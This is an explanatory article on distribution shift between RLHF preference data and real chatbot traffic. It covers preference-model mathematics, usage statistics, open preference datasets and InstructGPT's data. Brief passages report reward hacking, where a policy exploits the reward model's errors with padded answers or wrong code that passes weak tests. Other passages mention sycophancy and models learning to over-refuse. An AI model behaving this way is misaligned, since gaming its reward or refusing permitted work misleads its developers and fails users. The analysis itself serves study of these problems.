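# Distribution shift between preference-training data and real user traffic in RLHF

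## How RLHF uses data, and where that data can differ from real use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF became widely known when ChatGPT was released in late 2022. It is still a standard stage in making a chat model, though developers now combine it with other stages.

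All the human judgment in RLHF comes from a sample of people, prompts and answers, usually collected well before the finished model is released to the public. Public users may ask for different things and want something different from the answers. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives later. How much harm it does depends on which stage of training it affects.

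### The three steps and the data each one uses

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage, it continues text rather than replying to a user. In an example from The RLHF Book, an online textbook, a base model was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with unrelated text about online gambling law and the calendar.

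Three further steps turn such a model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which much later work builds on. In supervised fine-tuning, labellers write good answers to prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and the model learns to imitate them. In the second step, labellers rank several answers that the language model wrote to the same prompt, and a preference model, which many papers call a reward model, learns to predict the ranking. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this step. The last step, reinforcement learning, needs only prompts, and InstructGPT used about 31,000. The language model, now called the policy, writes an answer that no labeller sees, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers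 more probable.

The preference model rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that wins the comparison and $y_l$ the one that loses. A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of one means 73%, and a gap of three means 95%. Training picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss over the preference data $D$:

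$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\; \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the preference model scores the winner two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over $D$ only, so errors on kinds of prompts or answers that $D$ does not contain add nothing to the loss during training.

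Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best on this objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\text{RL}}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

The prompts come from a pool $\rho_{\text{RL}}$, and the policy writes the answers. The second term is the KL penalty. It compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the supervised model from the first step, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model incurs a penalty of about $2.3\beta$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used such a penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave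 two reasons for it. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the preference model saw in training. Developers were therefore guarding against one form of distribution shift before anyone had built a chat product with RLHF.

### What training maximises and what users get

A company that releases a chat model cares about something simpler, the average quality of the answers its users receive:

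$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\text{user}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\; u(x,y)$$

Here $\rho_{\text{user}}$ is the mix of prompts that users send, and $u(x,y)$ is the value that the person who sent $x$ would place on the answer $y$. There is no KL term because how far the model has moved from an earlier version doesn't itself matter to users. Each remaining term corresponds to one term in the training objective, and the two can differ.

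Reinforcement learning uses prompts from $\rho_{\text{RL}}$, while prompts in deployment come from $\rho_{\text{user}}$. The preference data used to train $r_\theta$ has its own pool of prompts, for which *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses a separate symbol, $\rho_{\text{label}}$. The two training pools can differ even within one project. InstructGPT's preference model was trained partly on prompts that labellers had made up, while its reinforcement learning used only prompts from customers. A mismatch between either training pool and what users ask is called *prompt shift*. For example, a labeller who has to invent a task might type "Explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old", while a user might paste in forty lines of emails from a landlord and add "what do I say".

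Prompt shift also grows with time, because users learn what a model can do. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024, into twelve periods. On a similarity scale where random samples of the collection scored 0.96 against each other, earlier and later prompts averaged 0.54. The later ones tended to be longer and to set out the format the user wanted. Small models that had learned from the earlier prompts then faced the same models with training data up to the test period. They lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, with GPT-4o as judge. That is a modest deficit, and it comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it shows that prompts drift without showing what the drift does to a preference model. (The paper's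 headline "73% average loss" is also a rate of lost comparisons, pushed up by tests across user groups and regions. It does not mean that quality fell by 73%.)

The answers can differ too, even though $y\sim\pi$ appears in both formulas, because $r_\theta$ learned from answers that some other model wrote, usually an earlier and less trained one. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from supervised models. *Response shift* happens when the policy's answers drift away from the ones the preference model learned to compare. Suppose the labellers saw answers of about a paragraph, and the longer ones were usually more complete. The preference model learns to score longer answers higher. After some thousands of training steps, the policy's score is still rising, but it now writes two pages in answer to a simple question.

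This shift can develop quickly, within a single training run, as the policy's answers change. It arises again whenever a developer reuses old preference data for a newer model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that collecting more of the same data does not fix the problem. Even with unlimited comparisons between the starting model's answers, the preference model that best fits those comparisons is generally not the one that best fits comparisons between the current policy's answers. The argument assumes that the preference model cannot reproduce human judgment exactly, which is true of every existing model. With enough data, a model that could do so would remain accurate as the answers changed.

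The score can also differ between training and deployment. Training uses $r_\theta$, an estimate of what labellers prefer, while deployment depends on $u$, what users want. The gap between the two groups is *judge shift*. For example, a nurse who asks for the usual adult dose of a common drug wants a number, but a labeller without medical training might prefer an answer with two paragraphs of warnings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions, culture, expertise and fatigue among the factors that affect such judgments. Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier project produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor. They responded by giving labellers detailed instructions and staying in constant contact with them, after which labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 73%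 of the time, so a preference model's accuracy should be read with the knowledge that even careful people disagree on about a quarter of the pairs. These measures aligned labellers with researchers, whose preferences may also differ from those of users.

How people judge answers also changes over time. Users who were once impressed by a long, eager answer may come to find it padded. Labellers' judgments shift too, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method does not account for this, since it treats all disagreement as noise around a fixed preference. The datasets usually record only the prompt, the answers, the choice and often the time, so it is hard to tell a labeller who was tired or whose judgment had changed from one who was careless.

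In practice the three shifts tend to occur together, so a drop in accuracy usually has no single identifiable cause. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for example, tests preference models on datasets they were not trained on. According to its appendix, the prompts, the sources of the answers and the labelling policies all change at once, so the drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to any one of them.

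### A worked example of prompt shift

Suppose a preference model picks the answer that people prefer in 78% of comparisons for prompts of type A, say short general questions, and in 55% for type B, say long documents with a request attached. The preference data is 90% A, so a test on held-out preference data gives

$$0.9 \times 78\% + 0.1 \times 55\% = 75.7\%.$$

Users send 40% A and 60% B. For them the figure is

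$$0.4 \times 78\% + 0.6 \times 55\% = 64.2\%.$$

The model is the same in both lines. Only the mix has changed, and more than eleven points have gone.

A developer who knows both mixes can calculate the second figure from the first dataset using importance weighting, which counts each comparison in proportion to how much more common its type is among users than in the data. Type A gets a weight of $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$ and type B a weight of $0.6/0.1 = 6$. Out of 1,000 held-out comparisons, 900 are of type A and the model gets 702 right; 100 are of type B and it gets 55 right. The weighted number correct is $702 \times (0.4/0.9) + 55 \times 6 = 312 + 330 = 642$. The total weight is 1,000, so the weighted accuracy is again 64.2%.

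This estimate is less precise because more than half of it now depends on 100 comparisons, which raises the standard error from about 1.3 percentage points to about 3. Tang and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch with the square root of the average squared weight, which is 1.94 here. In their analysis, this number multiplies the upper limit on the preference model's error in use, so this change of mix nearly doubles that limit.

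Reweighting also assumes that type B prompts from users are like type B prompts in the data, and that people would judge the answers in the same way. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) states the general condition that the frequency of inputs may change, but the relation between input and output must stay the same. Judge shift breaks that condition, and reweighting prompts cannot correct for it.

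Some prompts that users send never occur in training. Suppose users send 40% A, 50% B and 10% of a new type C. The weight for C is $0.1/0$, which is undefined, and the preference data contains no type C comparisons to weight. The developer knows only that A and B contribute 58.7 points, so the true accuracy lies between 58.7% and 68.7%, depending on C, and the preference data can't narrow that range. For their result to hold, Tang and colleagues must assume that every prompt users might send had some chance of appearing in the preference data, which rules out this case.

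### Why the average understates the problem

The 64.2% still describes a fixed set of answer pairs, but reinforcement learning changes the answers by raising the probability of those that score highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the preference model overrates it.

If a preference model scores sixteen equally good answers with random errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.8 points on average, even though the model has no bias. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same effect for learned policies in general, and notes that it occurs even when the underlying model is highly accurate on its training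 data.

The RLHF objective makes the effect exact. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If the score is the true value plus an error, $r_\theta = u + e$, then the error multiplies an answer's weight in the policy by $\exp(e/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that the preference model overrates by one point becomes about seven times as likely as its quality warrants, and one that it overrates by three points about 400 times. Underrated answers become rarer in the policy's output. An accuracy test counts all mistakes equally, but reinforcement learning amplifies the ones that overrate an answer. The error $e$ also includes judge shift, so a mild preference among labellers for confident phrasing can become a strong tendency in the policy.

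In the example, the preference model is barely better than chance on type B prompts, so its scores there contain more error for training to amplify and less information about quality. If the reinforcement-learning prompts include type B, the policy trains on something close to noise. If they don't, behavior learned on type A carries over to type B without the preference model scoring it there.

The KL penalty limits all this, since a larger $\beta$ shrinks the factor. But the penalty measures distance from the reference model, which doesn't reliably show where the preference model is wrong. Switching every answer to French may increase the KL divergence a lot without harming a French speaker, while changing "see a doctor" to "no need to see a doctor" could be harmful and may barely increase it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians,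 describes the danger as a policy that exploits weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. The result is usually called over-optimisation, meaning that the score keeps rising while people's actual preference stalls or falls.

Ackermann and colleagues tried reweighting here too. They retrained the preference model on its old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy would be likely to write. In theory, the missing-type problem does not arise, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero. In practice, the weights are so extreme that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. The full method did beat ordinary RLHF. In one summarisation test, judged by a larger reward model instead of humans, its summaries beat the reference summaries 71.7% of the time, compared with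 59.6% for ordinary RLHF. But updating only the reference model in the KL penalty, while keeping the old preference model, reached 67.5%, so about two thirds of the gain needed no reweighting. The more direct remedy is on-policy data, meaning new human comparisons of the current policy's own answers, which takes time and money to collect at every round.

### Two meanings of "rule-based reward"

Some developers supplement or replace the preference model's score with a reward for following an explicit written rule. The term "rule-based reward" covers two quite different methods, and distribution shift affects them differently.

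The reward can also come from a program that checks the answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common forms, in which the program compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns pass or fail. The RLHF Book calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and traces it through Tülu 3, an openly documented model, to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The checker isn't trained on preference data, so an unfamiliar style of answer can't fall outside its training distribution, though a policy can still produce wrong code that passes a weak set of tests. The method works only for prompts with a correct answer that someone has written down, which excludes requests such as help with a letter of condolence.

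The other device is a model trained to judge whether answers follow a written rule. For instance, a developer writes that the assistant should decline a dangerous request without lecturing the user, and a language model estimates whether each answer complies. DeepMind's Sparrow and OpenAI's safety training both used rewards of this kind. A written rule makes clear whose standard applies, which labellers' choices leave vague, though users may still want something else. The judge can misclassify answers unlike any in its own training data, and reinforcement learning will then favour the answers it wrongly passes, just as it favours those a preference model overrates.

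## What people ask chatbots, compared with what preference datasets contain

The worked example used an invented 40/60 mix of prompts. Data on real mixes is harder to get, because the companies that hold users' conversations publish only percentages, and researchers depend on volunteers for the conversations themselves. Both the percentages and the volunteered conversations show that about half of chatbot use is not in English. However, two of the best-known preference datasets contain only English.

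### What ChatGPT and Claude users ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of ChatGPT use. It draws on one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations sampled from May 2024 to June 2025. No researcher read the messages; a language model, GPT-5-mini, sorted each into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. In the paper's made-up example, the message "10 more" makes sense only after a request for things to do with teenagers.

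By mid-2025, about 29% of ChatGPT messages asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan. Writing and looking up information each accounted for about 24%. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages over the whole period. Two thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user had supplied.

OpenAI has since extended the series to September 2026, with a million messages a month. Using OpenAI's spreadsheets, Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of requests between July 2024 and September 2026, and help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. The work-related share dropped from 51.6% to 32.2%. A preference dataset matched to ChatGPT's traffic in July 2024 would therefore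 have about three times the current share of technical help and less than a quarter of the current share of media requests.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help fell because programmers moved to other tools, including agents, which carry out a task in many steps instead of answering a question. The newer figures leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they probably understate technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one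 task estimated to take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

Coding was the largest use of Claude in a sample of a million conversations from February 2026, at 35%, The Decoder reports. That figure is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 4.2%. Chatterji and colleagues attributed the gap between their result and an earlier Anthropic figure of 33% partly to different users and partly to Anthropic having included only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

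In its Economic Index report for June, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what Claude produced. Across ordinary chat and Cowork, a more agentic product, 17% of conversations produced explanations, 15% produced documents and reports, and about a sixth produced code and other technical work. The share of personal conversations rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turned from business letters to medical questions and emotional support. The mix of prompts a developer samples therefore depends on the day of the week.

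In the same report, the median conversation that people used to produce a blog post or article in chat or Cowork ran to 13 rounds, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a single human prompt. A preference dataset that pairs one prompt with two answers resembles neither case. In a long conversation, the ninth reply has to take into account everything the user rejected in the previous eight. In a single-prompt session, the user sees finished work whose quality depends on a series of decisions the model made without asking.

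### Conversations that anyone can read

WildChat is the main open record of how people talk to a chatbot. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts, and collected a million conversations averaging about two and a half turns. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 478,498 of the 1,039,785 transcripts, or 46%, as English.

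The other large log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, also holds a million conversations, mostly in English and averaging about two turns. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), users from up to 210,000 IP addresses talked with 25 models on a demo site for the open model Vicuna and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers.

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both record real people, but their contents differ. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring the two logs, found a distinct cluster of requests in WildChat for prompts to feed to Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had a cluster about chemistry. Neither subject is likely to be a major concern of the general public, and a few persistent users can produce such a cluster.

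A more serious problem with WildChat-4.8M, the newest WildChat release and the largest open log, is that its most recent data is the least reliable. One cleaning step in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, more than 200 per address. The remaining 2.5 million conversations came from 1.8 million addresses, fewer than 1.4 each. The later months still had huge spikes in daily conversations that did not look like people talking to a chatbot, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* dropped everything from September 2024 onwards, although the release runs to July 2025.

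### Who wrote the prompts in preference data, and who judged the answers

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, contains crowdworkers' conversations with the company's early assistants. UltraFeedback, from 2023, uses GPT-4 instead of human judges. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 and Meta's Community Alignment, both from 2025, use human judges and cover more languages. PRISM, from 2024, is smaller and was built to study disagreement.

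| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Judge of the answers | Languages | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers | English | Often several |
| UltraFeedback | Existing instruction datasets, including some shared chats | GPT-4 | English | One |
| HelpSteer3 | Mostly chatbot users, through shared logs such as WildChat | Paid specialists | English and 13 others | One or more |
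| Community Alignment | Paid participants in five countries | The same participants | Five | One or more |
| PRISM | Participants born or living in many countries | The same participants | Mostly English | Several |

None of these datasets collects judgments from people who asked a question because they needed help. HelpSteer3 has the most realistic prompts, but the specialists who choose between the answers never had the problems themselves. In HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and PRISM, the people who ask also choose between the answers, but they ask because they are paid to. Chatbot Arena's voters come closer, though many visit to test models. Reducing prompt shift therefore tends to increase judge shift in these datasets, because prompts taken from real users are usually judged by someone else.

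The prompts in these datasets are also tidier than much of what users type. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) graded the prompts in five open preference datasets for quality. In four, including UltraFeedback, over 75% were "good" or "excellent". The original HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer3, had a more even spread, with a noticeable share rated average or worse. Removing poor prompts, which curators tend to count as a flaw, also removes some of the training a chatbot needs to handle messages like "10 more" or a pasted email with no question.

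Outsiders can't measure how much a preference dataset differs from the messages people send ChatGPT, because those messages are private. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) made a smaller comparison, between 1,851 synthetic questions for testing a university's question-answering system and 322 that students had really asked. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the real ones 6.8. Class schedules were the subject of 27.0% of real questions and 8.3% of synthetic ones. The synthetic questions drew on 165 source documents and the real ones on 53, with the academic calendar alone answering a quarter of the real questions that any document could answer. The synthetic questions were spread across the system's contents, while students mostly asked about the same few things. The test concerned document retrieval and didn't measure how a preference model would score the answers, but labellers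 asked to invent a varied set of tasks could produce a similar mismatch.

Preference datasets also differ in how often users talk about themselves. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user), kept only examples in which the user makes a claim. Among these, claims about the user's own actions or work appeared in 47.9% of examples from HH-RLHF, 63.9% from Chatbot Arena and 69.4% from Community Alignment. ChatGPT users often bring their own drafts, as the writing figures show. A preference model trained on HH-RLHF gets proportionally fewer examples of people describing something they made or did, so it has less chance to learn when they would prefer criticism to praise.

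### How much preferences vary between people

The PRISM project, led by Hannah Rose Kirk, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked with language models from a set of 21 and scored their answers. Participants could choose any subject for some conversations, but others had to be about values or a controversial topic. Because the dataset links every score to the person who gave it, researchers can study whose preferences a model would learn from it.

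Participants of different ages and backgrounds brought up different subjects. Some models moved several places in the ranking when the researchers counted only participants from one region. A developer who had recruited labellers from one region could therefore have picked a different model as the best, even with the same instructions and models.

It is less clear how much of this reflects differences in taste. Participants judged answers to their own questions, so a model could rank lower in one region because people there asked about things it handled badly. Prompt shift would then look like judge shift. The sample also averages only 20 people per country, and two thirds of the conversation types steered participants towards values and controversy, where people disagree more than they do about practical tasks such as writing a spreadsheet formula. PRISM gives good reason to doubt that there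 is one set of human preferences to learn, but much weaker evidence of how much ordinary users differ between countries.

### How reliable the traffic figures are

Volunteers who go to a research site for free access to a chatbot are an unusual group. They have probably heard of the site from other enthusiasts, and they know that strangers may read what they write. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets as skewed towards casual use. HelpSteer3 and other datasets that take prompts from such chat logs inherit the skew.

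Company figures avoid that problem but have others. Outsiders can't check the labels on OpenAI's own sample. Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifiers with human judgment on messages from WildChat, so the evidence that the classifiers work on ChatGPT's users comes from a different group. OpenAI's classification instructions are public, though, so other researchers can use them on different conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an independent study with the same title as OpenAI's, applied them to conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

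Two of OpenAI's own estimates indicate how large the error could be. The 2025 paper put non-work messages at 53% in June 2024. The newer series, which uses the same instructions on a larger sample, starts at 48.4% in July 2024, as Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. The non-work share was rising at the time, so the July figure should have been higher. A gap of nearly five points doesn't call into question large trends, such as the decline of writing, but a developer shouldn't tune a dataset to match shares of two or three percent.

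The exclusions matter more for safety. Chatterji and colleagues left out accounts that OpenAI had banned, deleted conversations, and users who gave their age as under 18, in some cases for sound privacy reasons. But real traffic includes teenagers, people who regret what they typed and people who misuse the product, and a bad answer to one of them may do more damage than a bad answer to most people in the sample.

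### Why matching the traffic may be the wrong target

Chatterji and colleagues call the share of ChatGPT messages about companionship and emotional matters fairly small, with relationships and personal reflection making up 1.9%. ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is some 50 million a day. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons that matched this traffic would contain 190 about relationships and personal reflection.

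Whether 190 is enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let $p_k$ be the share of prompts of type $k$, $h_k$ the harm from a bad answer to one, and $n_k$ the number of comparisons the developer collects for that type. Assume that the preference model's error on each type shrinks with the square root of $n_k$, and that comparisons of one type teach it nothing about another. The expected harm is then proportional to

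$$\sum_k \frac{p_k h_k}{\sqrt{n_k}}.$$

With a fixed budget, this sum is smallest when one more comparison would help equally wherever the developer spent it. Setting the derivatives equal gives

$$n_k \;\propto\; (p_k h_k)^{2/3}.$$

Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous, and a bad answer to one does a hundred times the usual harm. Out of 10,000 comparisons, matching the traffic would assign 100 to dangerous prompts. The formula assigns them about 5,000, which reduces expected harm by nearly three quarters. If a bad answer is only ten times as harmful, the formula assigns them about 1,800. Even if all mistakes are equally harmful, it assigns the rare type about 450, because additional examples of the common type teach little by then. That reduces expected harm by only about 3% compared with matching, so matching is a reasonable choice for prompts of similar importance.

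Real preference models generalise somewhat from one type of prompt to another, which weakens the case for such extreme allocations. The harm figures are also guesses, because usage data can't show how much worse it is to mishandle a suicidal user than to botch a recipe. Overcollecting dangerous prompts may also teach a preference model to favour refusals, if most of the users in its training data have bad intentions.

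Traffic is also a flawed target because it depends on the model. People stop asking for things that a chatbot does badly, and they try new kinds of tasks as they gain experience. In OpenAI's 2026 adoption figures, users had tried twice as many distinct tasks on ChatGPT six months after signing up as they had at the start. A dataset matched to today's requests gives little weight to tasks that users have tried once and abandoned, although better training may help most with those tasks.

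Developers still need a test sample that matches real traffic, because without one they can't tell how often ordinary users get a poor answer. If they train on a different mix, they can keep it separate from the test sample. They can also report accuracy separately for rare prompts where mistakes do more harm, so that the average doesn't hide it.

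## InstructGPT: training on prompts from an API's users

OpenAI offered its 2020 language model, GPT-3, through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model and receive a continuation. InstructGPT is GPT-3 further trained with RLHF. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) announced that it had become the API's default in January 2022. Newer models surpassed it long ago, but it is an early case of a company training on its own customers' prompts, and OpenAI tried to measure how much using those prompts mattered.

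### Where the prompts came from

Ouyang and colleagues took customers' prompts only from the Playground, a web page where customers could type to a model by hand, and not from applications that customers had built on the API. The sample therefore covers only part of the API's use. Consent was easier to get in the Playground, where every switch to an InstructGPT model displayed a notice that OpenAI might train on the customer's prompts.

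At first there were hardly any suitable prompts to collect, because people seldom gave GPT-3 instructions. Instead, they typed the start of a document for it to continue, such as "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." Labellers therefore wrote the first prompts themselves. They invented some tasks freely, wrote others as an instruction followed by several worked examples, and based the rest on uses that companies had proposed when applying for API access. OpenAI trained a first model on labellers' answers to these prompts and put it on the API in early 2021. People who tried it in the Playground supplied the customer prompts for later versions.

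The labellers' prompts stayed in the training data, though unevenly:

| Training step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Preference model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The first figure overstates the labellers' variety, because the researchers turned each instruction with worked examples into several training prompts.

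The prompts and answers from the two sources also differed in length. In the supervised data, labellers' prompts averaged 437 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), and the answers to them averaged 38. Customers' prompts averaged 153 tokens and the answers 88. The worked examples account for some of the extra length of the labellers' prompts, but customers were also asking for more text and providing less input, so a developer who had only the labellers' prompts would have trained a model on a rather different task.

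### What the Playground left out

Developers use the Playground to try out ideas. The people who later use a developer's product don't appear in the data unless the developer pastes in something they wrote. Their interests may also differ from the developer's. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI also admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards their contacts.

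Cleaning changed the mix of prompts further. The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 from any one customer, so a company that sent the same template a million times would have little effect on the dataset. This made the data more varied, but the proportions of different kinds of prompts no longer matched those in the API's traffic. Labellers also skipped prompts when they couldn't tell what the user wanted, and generally when they lacked the expertise to judge the answer, so the preference model was trained on few prompts of either kind.

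Over 96% of the prompts were in English, and the researchers thought the true figure might be 99% because their language classifier made mistakes. About 8% of the customers' prompts were chats, often transcripts for the model to continue. But each reinforcement learning episode consisted of one prompt and one answer, so it never included a user's reaction to that answer.

For the main test, the researchers used 3,196 prompts from customers who were absent from the training data, so that a model couldn't do well merely because it had trained on other prompts by the same person. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the researchers added a carefully written introduction with examples to GPT-3's prompts, the figure was 71%. But the test customers were Playground users too, so the result can't show how the model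 would do in production.

A second test, which came closer to measuring prompt shift, used prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. These were usually text for the model to continue and seldom instructions. The results were much the same, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than on prompts written for InstructGPT. This is decent evidence that the gains hold when people phrase requests differently, at least among OpenAI's existing customers.

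### The comparison with academic datasets

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two publicly available collections of academic language datasets, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Each task in these collections comes with an instruction, for example to classify a text or answer a question about it. For each collection, the researchers kept the version saved during training whose answers to customers' prompts scored highest according to InstructGPT's own preference model. If anything, this favoured FLAN and T0, since it picked the versions best suited to the test. FLAN's score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more training would probably not have helped.

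On a seven-point quality scale, both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the carefully written introduction. Both did worse than InstructGPT's supervised model, the version from before reinforcement learning. The win rates tell the same story:

| Model | Wins against the supervised model | InstructGPT's wins against it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% | – |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 29.8% | 78% |
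| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 26.8% | 79% |

Ouyang and colleagues' main explanation is prompt shift. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of the customers' prompts, while about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. They add that public datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as real users'. In the published version of the paper, they more cautiously call the difference in tasks only part of the reason.

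InstructGPT's win rates of 78% against the FLAN model and 79% against the T0 model can't be attributed to its data alone, because it was also trained with a preference model and reinforcement learning, while the other two had only supervised training. The supervised model is a cleaner comparison, since it started from the same GPT-3 and also learned by imitating example answers. It beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time and the T0 model about 73%, with some 13,000 training examples against roughly 900,000. So the data mattered a great deal even without reinforcement learning.

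The experiment shows that FLAN and T0 were a poor preparation for what OpenAI's customers wanted, but it doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers or the evaluators. Only 11% of the supervised model's prompts came from customers, so real traffic is unlikely to explain most of its lead. Labellers wrote the other prompts, basing some on what customers planned to do, and wrote all the answers. The same team of contractors carried out the main evaluations, and they may have preferred answers in a style they had helped to create.

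The win rates also can't show how much of InstructGPT's lead comes from its data and how much from its method. InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73.4% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula held across all these comparisons, it would have beaten the FLAN model about 87% of the time, but it did so 78% of the time. So InstructGPT's advantage over the supervised model and the supervised model's advantage over the FLAN model don't simply add up.

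Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) later ran the reverse test, evaluating InstructGPT on academic tasks. For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, they collected more than 1,600 such tasks with written instructions and trained an 11-billion-parameter model on some of them. On 119 English tasks it had not seen, this model beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, a 100-point measure of how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. InstructGPT's training had also lowered its scores on some academic benchmarks, though its developers partly reversed the loss.

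*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to holding the training method constant. It compares GPT-3 fine-tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions with an early InstructGPT model that had also had only supervised training. On unseen academic tasks, the fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 49.5 on ROUGE-L and InstructGPT scored 40.8. On 252 new instructions for tasks such as writing emails and programming, InstructGPT did much better. Each model beat the other on the kind of prompt it had trained on, which supports the prompt-shift explanation. However, the researchers wrote the 252 instructions and judged the answers themselves, so some of the reversal may come from the change of measure. Training on academic tasks also teaches a model the short answer format that scores well on ROUGE-L.

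### Whether other people shared the labellers' preferences

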